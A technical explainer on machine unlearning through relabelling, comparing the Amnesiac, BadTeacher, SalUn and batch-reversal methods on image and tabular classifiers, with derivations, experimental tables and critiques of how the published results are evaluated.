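# Relabelling methods for machine unlearning: how Amnesiac, BadTeacher and SalUn label the data to be forgotten

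## What unlearning by relabelling tries to do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Relabelling is one of the less computationally demanding ways to attempt this. The model's owner gives those examples new labels and briefly trains the existing model on them. Most of the research uses image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list.

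### Why deleting the data is not enough

Deleting a photograph from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. The model holds no copy of the photograph that could be found and deleted, only weights, often millions of them, which training sets through many small updates. For each update, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One image contributes to many updates, each shared with the rest of its batch, and every update starts from the weights that the previous ones produced. As Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) point out in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, subtracting the updates that involved an image therefore does not produce the model that training without it would have produced, because the later updates would have been different.

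Information that remains in a model's weights can leak. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Graves and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. An attacker who finds out that a person's record was used to train it may be able to work out that person's bankruptcy history.

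The usual motive for unlearning is European law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board lists in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The board had already concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The French regulator CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), extends the right to any model that is not anonymous, though it lets the cost of retraining count against a request.

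### The retrained model as the yardstick

The *forget set*, $D_f$, contains the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove, and the *retain set*, $D_r$, contains the rest. The *original model* is the model trained on both sets, before any unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Retraining leaves out the forget set, so nothing in the new model's weights can come from it. That makes retraining a form of exact unlearning, as Kurmanji and colleagues explain in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), but each new request would mean repeating the whole training run. Some exact schemes reduce this computation but must be set up before training. In SISA training, for example, the owner splits the data among several sub-models from the start and later retrains only the sub-models that a request affects. That does not help someone who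 already has an ordinary trained network.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model to try to make it behave like a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Models in the dark* that approximate methods may leave residual effects and that there is no standard way to check for them. They also report that many consider full retraining the most GDPR-compliant option, while lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a person can demand retraining.

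Relabelling is approximate unlearning, and its appeal is that it is faster than retraining. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) timed both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a tenth of the training images as the forget set. Retraining an 18-layer network took 43.29 minutes. Finetuning the original model (training it briefly from its existing weights) with random labels on the forget set took 2.64 minutes.

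### How a label moves a model

For each image, the last layer of a classifier produces one score $z_k$ per class $k$. The scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_k$ that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training compares these probabilities with a target $t$, which is also a list of probabilities over the classes. A *hard label* puts all the probability on one class, as in "cat, 100%". A *soft label* spreads it over several. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy:

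$$H(t,p) = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label on class $c$, the cross-entropy loss reduces to a single term, $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives class $c$. The loss is zero when $p_c = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches zero, so reducing it means raising $p_c$.

For soft labels, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use it to train one network towards the outputs of another:

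$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p) = \sum_k t_k \log\frac{t_k}{p_k} = H(t,p) - H(t)$$

Here $H(t) = -\sum_k t_k \log t_k$ is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out it is. The divergence is zero exactly when $p$ equals $t$. If the target stays fixed during finetuning, $H(t)$ is constant, so KL divergence and cross-entropy give the model the same gradient. For a hard label, $H(t)$ is zero, so the two are equal.

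How hard they push takes three lines to derive. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Because the target probabilities sum to one, the cross-entropy becomes

$$H(t,p) = -\sum_k t_k z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} - t_i = p_i - t_i$$

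The gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers a class's score when the model gives that class more probability than the target does, and raises it when the model gives less.

Suppose a model with three classes sees a picture of a cat and returns 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship. Under the true label, the gradient is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), which makes the model slightly more confident in cat. If the label changes to "ship", the gradient becomes (0.90, 0.08, −0.98), which strongly lowers the cat score and raises the ship score. A soft label with a third of the probability on each class gives roughly (0.57, −0.25, −0.31). This also lowers the cat score, but it raises both of the others, and the gradient falls to zero as the three probabilities become equal.

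Real networks are often far more confident than this on images they have trained on. Further training with the old labels therefore changes little, because almost no gradient is left. A new label that differs from the model's prediction produces a gradient near its maximum from the first step.

The scores are not free to move by themselves, of course. They depend on the weights $\theta$, and by the chain rule the gradient that reaches the weights is

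$$\nabla_\theta H = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_\theta z_k$$

The same weights also produce the scores for every other image, so an update meant for one cat image can shift the predictions for cats in general, or for dogs. Much of the design of relabelling methods is meant to limit that damage.

### The recipe

Stripped of their differences, relabelling methods proceed like this:

1. Start from the weights of the original model.
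2. Give each example in the forget set a new target.
3. Usually, mix in examples from the retain set, with their true labels or with the original model's own outputs as targets.
4. Finetune on the mixture for a few passes and stop.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, write the objective for unlearning methods in general as a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_r(\theta; D_r) + \lambda\, L_f(\theta; D_f)$$

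The retain loss $L_r$ preserves the model's performance on the retain set, the forget loss $L_f$ trains it towards the new targets, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda = 0$, the owner finetunes on the retain set alone and hopes that the model forgets the rest, which happens slowly. In the CIFAR-10 test in *SalUn*, after ten passes of such finetuning the model classified 99.37% of the forget set correctly, against 94.76% for the retrained model. Much of the reason is that the model already fits the retain set, so the gradient is small and changes the weights little. When $\lambda$ is very large, the owner in effect finetunes only on the relabelled forget-set examples, and nothing in the loss preserves performance on the other data.

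Another way to unlearn the forget set is gradient ascent, which keeps the true labels and reverses the sign of the gradient, so that each step increases the loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. When Fan and colleagues used it to remove a whole class, accuracy on the retain set dropped to 38.92%. Relabelling turns the task back into ordinary training, which minimises a loss that cannot go below zero.

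The recipe requires the forget set, so the owner has to keep the data a little longer to unlearn it. Graves and colleagues see no legal obstacle in this, since the GDPR allows up to a month for removal.

Relabelling methods differ in the target that replaces the old label and in which weights finetuning may change. Graves and colleagues use random wrong labels and finetune all the weights. They called this method "Unlearning", but later papers call it Amnesiac. In the original paper, "Amnesiac Unlearning" is a different method, which subtracts stored weight updates and relabels nothing. BadTeacher, from Chundawat and colleagues, also finetunes all the weights but uses the outputs of an untrained network as targets. SalUn returns to random labels but changes only selected weights.

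### What counts as success

Requests to forget come in two main kinds. In *class forgetting*, the forget set is every example of one class, such as all the aeroplanes. In *random-sample forgetting*, it is a random draw from all the classes, which is closer to what happens when individuals ask for erasure. Some experiments remove a sub-class, a case in between, such as babies within a broader class of people.

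Three of the usual measures are accuracies. *Forget accuracy* is the share of the forget set that the model classifies correctly, according to the true labels. Many papers report 100% minus this figure and call it "unlearning accuracy". *Retain accuracy* is the same share on the retain set, and *test accuracy* is the share on images not used in training. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) still groups these three as the standard metrics. Most studies also run a membership inference attack on the forget set and report the running time.

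None of these numbers means much until the retrained model's figure stands next to it. Fan and colleagues measured the following for retrained models on CIFAR-10:

| Measure, for the retrained model | Random tenth removed | One class removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.76% | 0% |
| Retain accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 94.26% | 92.47% |
| Share of forget set that the attack judges unused in training | 12.88% | 100% |
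| Running time | 43.29 min | 41.93 min |

When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it still classifies about 95% of it correctly. The forget set consists of ordinary images of cats and trucks, and the retain set is full of similar ones, so the model does about as well on the forget set as on the test images. When the forget set is a whole class, the retrained model has no examples from which to learn that class and never predicts it correctly. A forget accuracy of zero is therefore ideal for class forgetting but a serious failure for random-sample forgetting.

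The attack figures need even more care because the attack is a weak detector. None of the retrained models had used any of the forget set, yet in the random case the attack classified only about 13% of those images as unused. It can still show whether an unlearned model looks different from a retrained one, and a score far above 13% is as much a discrepancy as one far below. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. Fan and colleagues count the images that the attack classifies as unused, while Chundawat and colleagues report the probability that an image was used, in which case a lower figure suggests more forgetting.

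The right forget accuracy can differ widely between two classes in the same dataset. Chundawat and colleagues trained networks to sort images into 20 broad classes and then removed one sub-class at a time. A model retrained without rockets put only 3% of rocket images in the right vehicle class, while one retrained without babies still put 82% of baby images in the people class, presumably because it had learned what people look like from the children and adults in the retain set. An unlearning method that lowered accuracy on the babies to 3% as well would be much further from its goal, which is to match the retrained model's 82%.

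*Over-forgetting* means making the model worse on the forget set than the retrained model is. It lowers accuracy and may also defeat the purpose of unlearning. Chundawat and colleagues imagine a classifier that must forget Boeing aircraft but keeps the other aeroplanes in its training data. A retrained model would still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. If the unlearned model instead classifies every Boeing as an animal or a mushroom while getting other unfamiliar aeroplanes right, it must still be able to distinguish Boeings from the rest. An observer could then use the consistent errors to identify the images that someone wanted removed. Chundawat and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, the common name for drawing attention to something by trying to hide it.

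Fan and colleagues measure closeness to the retrained model by taking the absolute difference from it on forget, retain and test accuracy and on the attack score, then averaging the four. Later papers on SalUn's benchmarks use this *average gap*, which is convenient but fairly crude. Plain finetuning on the retain set removes little of the forget set's influence, yet its average gap is only 3.78 points, because two of the four terms, retain and test accuracy, hardly change when a method does almost nothing.

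## Random wrong labels: the Amnesiac method

### Two methods and a shared name

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh called relabelling "Unlearning" and subtracting weight updates "Amnesiac Unlearning". They published the final version of their paper in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in May 2021, so later work often dates both methods to that year.

The paper calls its relabelling method "Unlearning", an awkward name in a field called machine unlearning. Perhaps for that reason, many later researchers named the method after the paper's title instead. Chundawat and colleagues use "Amnesiac learning" to mean finetuning with random labels. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses *Amnesiac* in the same sense, and *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes random labelling as following "the Amnesiac paradigm". Other work keeps the original meaning, which is subtracting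 updates. In the benchmark *MUBox* (2025), the "Amnesiac" entry has a test accuracy of 69.70%, against 92.93% for the retrained model. That result is for subtracting updates, so it shouldn't be counted against random labels. Clearer names for the two methods are *Amnesiac relabelling* and *batch reversal*.

Papers also disagree about who invented random labelling. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) credits a 2020 conference paper by Golatkar and colleagues. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, credit Graves and colleagues, and cite Golatkar's group for gradient ascent instead. Both techniques appear in the earlier paper, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto first released as a preprint in 2019. However, they used random labels only as a baseline and argued that these remove very little information.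 Their own methods add noise to the weights.

Graves and colleagues do not cite that paper, and several groups seem to have had the idea independently. *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (2020) also trains a network to forget by giving it random labels or, in another version, the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Golatkar's paper was the first of these to use random labels, while Graves and colleagues recommended them as a practical method for a model's owner.

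### The label rule

To remove a whole class, the owner replaces the label of every example in it with a randomly chosen incorrect one. To remove selected examples, the owner replaces each one in the dataset with a few copies that have random incorrect labels. In both cases, the owner then trains the original model for a few epochs (passes through the data) on the modified dataset, which still includes the whole retain set with its true labels.

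Graves and colleagues do not say how to draw the label. The usual reading, which *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) writes out, is that every wrong class is equally likely:

$$\tilde y \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{Y} \setminus \{y\})$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the list of classes, $y$ the true label and $\tilde y$ the new one. If the owner of a digit classifier wants to remove about 6,000 images of threes, about 670 of them are relabelled as each of the other nine digits.

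Graves and colleagues specify only "a small number" of copies and don't explain why they use them. One likely benefit is that the copies give each relabelled image more weight in training, since a single image easily has little influence among tens of thousands of others. Copies with different wrong labels also pull the model towards several classes at once. Later descriptions tend to omit the copies. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* describes Amnesiac as relabelling each example once, which is correct for forgetting a class but not for forgetting selected examples.

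The method has no explicit setting for the balance between forgetting and retaining. Since each example in the modified dataset counts once, the total loss is

$$|D_r|\,L_r + |D_f|\,L_f = |D_r|\left(L_r + \frac{|D_f|}{|D_r|}\,L_f\right)$$

where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the retain set and on the relabelled forget set. The weight $\lambda$ on the forget loss is therefore $|D_f|/|D_r|$, or 1/99 when the owner removes one of a hundred equally large classes.

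The relabelled images dominate the first updates, even though there are 99 retain images for each of them, because their gradients are much larger. Suppose the original model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on every training image. The gradient on that class's score is then about 0.001 for an image with its true label and about 0.999 for a relabelled one. Even if the gradients of the 99 retain images all pointed the same way, they would add up to only about 0.1. As the first updates cause errors on the retain set, its gradients grow and start to correct the damage.

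Several variants change how the labels are drawn:

- *Forget or Fine-tune?* draws from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, about a tenth of the forget set keeps its true label.
- *Deep Unlearn* (2024) also draws from all the classes but repeats the draw in every epoch, so the model has less chance to memorise one particular wrong label for each image.
- Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, use every wrong label at once. For each image to be removed, they train on one batch that contains a copy for each incorrect class.

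Li and Ghosh's small test on handwritten digits shows how little accuracy alone can reveal. After they removed 100 images, one request at a time, the model still classified 99% of them correctly, as did the original model and a retrained one. This result fits perfect unlearning and no unlearning equally well. After 600 removals, test accuracy had dropped to 96.99%, against 99.14% for the retrained model. The damage also depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With Adam, a common choice, accuracy soon fell to the level of random guessing, but with AdaDelta it did not fall at all. Li and Ghosh ran no attack, so the AdaDelta models may have forgotten the images or may have hardly changed.

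### Batch reversal

Batch reversal requires preparation during the original training. For each batch $b$ in each epoch $e$, the owner records which examples it contained, $D_{e,b}$, and the change it made to the weights, $\Delta_{e,b}$. The trained weights $\theta$ are the initial weights plus all of these changes. To forget $D_f$, the owner subtracts every change that came from a batch with at least one forget-set example in it:

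$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{(e,b)\,:\; D_{e,b} \cap D_f \neq \emptyset} \Delta_{e,b}$$

The result still differs from the retrained model, and *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) classes batch reversal as an imperfect method without guarantees. However, the owner can process requests one by one or all together and reach the same weights.

The method suits small deletions because the share of batches it must undo rises quickly with the size of the forget set. If the forget set is a fraction $f$ of the data and each batch holds $s$ randomly chosen examples, about $1-(1-f)^s$ of the batches contain at least one forget example. With 60,000 training images and batches of 64, forgetting one image affects about 0.1% of the batches, forgetting a hundred affects about 10%, and forgetting a tenth of the data affects 99.9%. Subtracting nearly every update would take the network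 most of the way back to its random starting point.

In their test with handwritten digits, Graves and colleagues trained with only 100 examples of the class to be removed, because removing a full class would have affected almost every batch. They found that accuracy stays close to its original level when the owner subtracts the updates from 1% of the batches or fewer. Beyond that it falls quickly, although a short round of finetuning repairs the drop. Larger batches make the drop worse, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also notes. A larger batch is more likely to contain an example from the forget set, and subtracting its update also discards what the model learned from more of the other images.

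The other drawback is storage. A typical 18-layer image network has about 11 million weights, so each stored update takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight. One epoch of 60,000 images in batches of 64 produces 938 updates, or roughly 42 gigabytes. In the *MUBox* tests, batch reversal needed 427.99 gigabytes, while SalUn needed 0.09. An owner who knows in advance which examples people might ask to remove can store only the updates that involve those examples.

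Either way, the owner has to decide before training, which rules the method out for models that already exist. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports no known implementation for large language models and says one is unlikely to be feasible. Graves and colleagues recommend batch reversal for single examples or small sets, and relabelling for larger deletions or for owners who can't afford the storage.

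### The experiments of 2020

Graves and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with two standard datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 has small colour photographs in 100 classes. The baseline in their experiments finetunes the original model on the retain set, which is the training data without the forget set. They call this "naive retraining" and at one point describe it as training the model anew, but they report no results for a model trained from scratch.

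On CIFAR-100, after ten epochs of continued training, the model still classified about 40% of the target data correctly. With Amnesiac relabelling, accuracy on the target data was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five. Batch reversal lowered it immediately. Accuracy on the other data stayed high with relabelling. With batch reversal, which had removed about 6% of the batches, it fell at first but recovered after a little more training. Results on MNIST were similar.

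They also tried to recover images of the digit 3 from the MNIST models by *model inversion*. The attacker starts with a blank image plus a little noise, computes how each pixel affects the loss for class 3, and changes the pixels step by step until the model classifies the image as a 3 with high confidence. If the attack works, the result looks something like the training images of 3s. After ten epochs of continued training, the reconstructed 3s were still somewhat recognisable. With relabelling, they became useless almost at once. Batch reversal left dark, jumbled images with a hint of the right shape, which faded with further training.

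Graves and colleagues judged these images by eye because they knew of no acceptable way to measure how recognisable an image is. They ran several attacks on each model and kept the images that looked most like a three, so the selection at least favours the attacker.

A more basic limit of the test is that the attack relies only on the model's score for class 3. After relabelling, no image in the dataset has that label, so finetuning teaches the model to give class 3 a low probability for every image. The attack may therefore fail even if the earlier layers can still tell a three from other digits.

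The membership inference attack used CIFAR-100 and a set of individual examples. To build it, Graves and colleagues trained 16 *shadow models*, stand-ins for the target model whose training data the attacker knows. From the shadow models' outputs, they trained small networks to tell training examples from others. They report *recall*, the share of the target examples that the attack correctly identifies as training data:

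| Stage | Continued training | Amnesiac relabelling | Batch reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| After removal, before further training | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 to 5 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall in the attack's recall from 0.975 to zero in one epoch is the most striking figure in the paper, but the results for continued training make it much less convincing. Continued training also reduced recall to 0.092 after one epoch and to zero after three. Yet Graves and colleagues reject continued training as far too slow, and their own inversion test still recovered a recognisable digit after ten epochs of it. The attack is therefore not a sensitive detector, since its recall was zero after only three epochs of a method that forgets so poorly.

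The advantage of relabelling after one epoch may also amount to very few images. The non-zero recall values that Graves and colleagues report match 116/119, 11/119 and 7/119 to all eight printed decimal places. If the attack set did contain 119 images, the two methods differed by eleven images at that point.

Recall also does not measure how often the attack flags images that the model never trained on. An attack that always answered "not in the training data" would have a recall of zero on any model. Graves and colleagues do not report the attack's recall on a retrained model, and there is no reason to expect it to be zero. Using a different attack, Chundawat and colleagues found an average membership probability of 0.52 for rocket images on a network retrained without rockets, and 0.84 for baby images on one retrained without babies. A result of zero for baby images on an unlearned model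 would have made that model easier to tell apart from the retrained one.

Graves and colleagues stress that accuracy and the two attacks do not measure how much information about the forget set remains, and that they know of no method that does. They also assume that the attacker can inspect the current model's weights but has no copy of an earlier version. This assumption is significant for any model its owner has already released, because someone who kept the original could compare the two versions.

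### Random labels against a retrained model

The comparison missing from their paper is in the earlier one. Golatkar and colleagues finetuned a small image network for ten epochs on all its training data, with random labels on the forget set, and set it beside a retrained model. They used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces in which each of the ten classes is one person. In each case they removed either a whole class or 100 images from it. They report errors, which become these accuracies:

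| Forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 0% | 11.9% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| 100 images from a CIFAR-10 class | 80.7% | 100% | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| One person in Lacuna-10 | 0% | 9.8% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| 100 images of one person | 84.7% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 88.0% |

When Golatkar and colleagues used random labels to forget whole classes, the results came close to retraining, but the model still classified about 10% of the forget set correctly. The likely cause is how they drew the labels. They describe the step once as resampling and once as shuffling. It can't have been shuffling, since all the images in each forget set had the same label and swapping identical labels changes nothing. If they drew from all ten classes, about one image in ten would have kept its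 true label, which matches the 10%. The Amnesiac rule excludes the true label, which avoids this problem.

Random labels had too little effect when only 100 images were to be forgotten. The CIFAR-10 model still classified all 100 correctly, whereas the retrained model got about a fifth of them wrong. A hundred relabelled images have little weight among thousands of others. The extra copies in the Amnesiac rule might help here, but neither paper tests that.

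Golatkar and colleagues also measured *relearn time*, the number of epochs the unlearned model needs to learn the forget set again from its true labels. The model finetuned with random labels relearned the data much faster than a retrained model learned it. They concluded that the new labels had changed the network's outputs but left most of the information in its weights. The uncertainty of the model's predictions on the forget set also clustered suspiciously around that of pure guessing, unlike a retrained model's. Golatkar and colleagues call this a Streisand effect.

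Their own noise-based methods did better on relearn time but caused errors of 2.3% to 8.8% on the retain set, compared with at most 0.1% for random labels. These tests used a simple version of random labelling a year before Amnesiac relabelling existed, so they don't establish how well the later method works. Chundawat and colleagues compared Amnesiac relabelling with retrained models, treating it as the main competitor to BadTeacher.

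## Labels from an untrained network: BadTeacher

Amnesiac relabelling trains a model to give a definite wrong answer for each example in the forget set. Chundawat and colleagues wanted the unlearned model to have no definite answer for these examples, so they took their labels from an untrained network with random weights. They presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2023. Later papers call it BadTeacher or Bad Teaching, after the original paper's title.

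### Two teachers and a student

BadTeacher adapts *knowledge distillation*, in which a student network trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. It uses two teachers, whose weights stay fixed. The *competent teacher*, $T_s$, is the original model, and the *incompetent teacher*, $T_d$, is usually an untrained network of the same design. (The subscripts stand for "smart" and "dumb".) The student, $S$, starts as a copy of the original model and becomes the unlearned model through training.

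Each example $x$ has an *unlearning label* $l_u$, which is 1 if the example belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set. The loss is

$$L(x,l_u) = (1-l_u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l_u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

One of the two terms is always zero, so the unlearning label determines which teacher the student learns from. Finetuning on this loss moves the student's outputs towards the untrained network's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original model's on the retain set.

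In an appendix, Cheng and Amiri write that BadTeacher maximises the divergence from the incompetent model. This gets the sign of the forget term wrong and would have almost the opposite effect. They also put the student first in the divergence. If the incompetent teacher gives each of $K$ classes the same probability, their version equals $\log K - H(S)$, where $H(S)$ is the entropy of the student's output. This is largest when the student is certain of one class, so maximising it would favour a model that stays as confident about the forget set as it was before. The error may only be a slip, because the sentence before it describes the aim correctly. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) uses the correct sign and applies the loss to text, with a fixed smaller model as the incompetent teacher.

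### One training step

The finetuning data are the whole forget set and a sample of the retain set, 30% of it in the main experiments. For images, Chundawat and colleagues make a single pass through this mixture. Each step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch that may contain examples from both sets.
2. It runs the batch through the student. It also runs the forget examples through the incompetent teacher and the retain examples through the competent one.
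3. It computes the divergence between each teacher output and the matching student output, and averages these over the batch.
4. It updates the student's weights to reduce the average.

Suppose that, for a cat image from the forget set, the student returns 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship, and the incompetent teacher returns 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. The divergence is about 1.18 and the gradient on the scores is (0.60, −0.28, −0.32), so the step lowers the cat score and raises the other two by similar amounts.

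A retain image in the same batch contributes almost nothing to the update at first, because the student is still a copy of the competent teacher and their outputs agree. As with Amnesiac, retain images contribute more once the updates for the forget set have changed the student's predictions on them.

Both teachers are fixed, so each always gives the same output for the same image. The owner could therefore run them once, store the outputs as soft labels, and delete both teachers before finetuning. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* describes BadTeacher as finetuning on a softly labelled dataset, and groups it with Amnesiac for that reason.

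The loss does not use the true class of any example, so the owner needs only the examples and a list of which ones to forget. It also means that finetuning preserves the original model's mistakes on the retain set along with its correct predictions. The soft labels for the retain set may also carry traces of the forget set. A model trained on rockets might give a picture of a tower a small probability of being a rocket, and the student is then trained to reproduce that probability. Chundawat and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

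### The case for random-looking outputs

Chundawat and colleagues choose their labels to avoid the Streisand effect. In their example, a classifier that consistently misclassifies Boeings reveals what it was meant to forget. They argue that forget accuracy should match what the model would achieve through ordinary generalisation. If the retain set contains similar images, forget accuracy may fall slightly, stay the same or even rise.

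An untrained network's outputs do not depend on any training data. Chundawat and colleagues expect these outputs to give the student "random knowledge" about the forget set, instead of making it consistently wrong about that data.

This is a good argument against forcing errors, but it doesn't obviously support BadTeacher's labels. If finetuning reached the minimum of the forget loss, the student would give all classes nearly equal probabilities for every Boeing, while still making confident predictions for other aeroplanes. An observer could then pick out the Boeings by the student's low confidence, and Golatkar and colleagues had already called much the same pattern a Streisand effect. Chundawat and colleagues themselves call equal probabilities for all classes an undesirable outcome. To avoid it, the method depends on stopping early and on retain images that resemble the forgotten ones.

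### Forgetting part of a class

In their main image tests, Chundawat and colleagues removed single sub-classes, such as rockets, from the 20 broad classes, each of which combines five CIFAR-100 classes. These are the results for ResNet-18. The attack columns give the average probability, according to a membership inference attack, that the forgotten images were training data:

| Forgotten sub-class | Forget accuracy, original | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, BadTeacher | Attack, retrained | Attack, BadTeacher |
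|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mushroom | 78% | 4% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Baby | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Lamp | 77% | 14% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Forget accuracy follows the retrained model's quite well, even though the targets for rockets and babies are equally uninformative. The retain images probably explain the difference between rockets and babies, as they do for retraining, because they include plenty of people but few vehicles that look like a rocket. Accuracy on the retained sub-classes was only 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than the original model's.

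BadTeacher matched the retrained model less closely on a vision transformer, a different type of image network. Its accuracy was too high on rockets (17%, against 9% for the retrained model) and mushrooms (17% against 4%), and too low on babies (77% against 92%).

The attack results are harder to defend, because BadTeacher's attack score is below the retrained model's in all ten sub-class tests on the two networks. On rockets, the score fell from 0.98 to about 0.00, which Chundawat and colleagues present as a success, but the retrained model, which had never seen those images, scored 0.52. By the standard of their own Boeing argument, such a low score is a fault because it marks the forgotten images as unusual. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) notes that, in general, an abnormally small attack score gives an attacker as much information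 as a very large one.

This is probably because such attacks rely on confident predictions, which are typical of training data. Training the student to imitate an untrained network's outputs makes it less confident about the forgotten images than an ordinary model is about images it has never seen.

Other researchers have found the same thing. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) removed whole groups from the 20-class dataset in ten tests. The attack flagged at most 0.06% of the forgotten images as training data after BadTeacher, but between 1.36% and 22.96% on retrained models. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* repeated the rocket test and got 0% for BadTeacher and 21.68% for the retrained model. Amnesiac and SalUn also scored 0% in that test, so the problem isn't limited to untrained teachers.

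### BadTeacher against Amnesiac

Chundawat and colleagues also compared their method with Amnesiac relabelling on two datasets without images. One contains records from patients with epilepsy. Each record has 178 measurements and one of five labels, and the forget set was 50 or 100 random records. The other contains smartphone sensor readings from 30 people doing six kinds of activity, and the forget set was all the readings from one person.

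Besides accuracy, "Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?" reports *activation distance*, the average straight-line distance between the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give for the same forget-set example. It is zero when the models agree completely and about 1.41 when each is certain of a different class.

| Forget set | Original | Retrained | Amnesiac | BadTeacher | Distance, Amnesiac | Distance, BadTeacher |
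|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket images | 82% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Baby images | 93% | 82% | 78% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50 seizure records | 98% | 70% | 30% | 74% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 100 seizure records | 96% | 73% | 40% | 70% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Activity, person 1 | 100% | 99.13% | 53.03% | 94.24% | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Activity, person 3 | 99.41% | 99.41% | 75.95% | 95.31% | 0.49 | 0.13 |

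(The middle four columns are forget accuracies. For 100 seizure records, the text of the paper gives 90%, 70% and 74% for the original model, the retrained model and BadTeacher, which doesn't match its table, but BadTeacher is close to the retrained model either way.)

On the seizure and activity data, BadTeacher's results are clearly closer to those of retraining than Amnesiac's are. Amnesiac showed the over-forgetting that Chundawat and colleagues warn about. It reduced accuracy on 50 seizure records to 30%, while a model that had never seen them got 70% right.

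The two methods hardly differ on images. Both are one point from the retrained model on rockets, and Amnesiac is a point closer on babies. Their activation distances are nearly equal, and large. BadTeacher's average distance on rockets is 0.67, almost half the maximum, which makes it hard to accept Chundawat and colleagues' conclusion that its outputs there are very close to the retrained model's. They base that conclusion on a different measure, a divergence of 0.04.

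In the seizure results, the model's accuracy on the retained data was oddly high after BadTeacher forgot 50 records. It was 82.69%, compared with 71.91% for the original model and 72.26% for the retrained one. Amnesiac, at 76.04%, was closer to retraining. Chundawat and colleagues don't explain the rise. The original model also got 98% of the forget set right but only 72% of the retained data, which is strange because it was trained on both. Perhaps the 72% figure comes from test data.

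The paper also gives no learning rate or number of epochs for Amnesiac, and forget accuracy depends heavily on both. When *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* tuned Amnesiac to match the retrained model's forget accuracy, the difference was below one point in all six of its random-sample tests. Amnesiac's 30% on the seizure records may therefore be partly due to finetuning for too long or with too high a learning rate.

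### Forgetting whole classes

Chundawat and colleagues compared BadTeacher with UNSIR on forgetting whole classes. UNSIR first trains the model on specially constructed noise to damage its knowledge of a class, then finetunes it to repair the rest of its knowledge. The retrained model and UNSIR both had a forget accuracy of 0% in every test.

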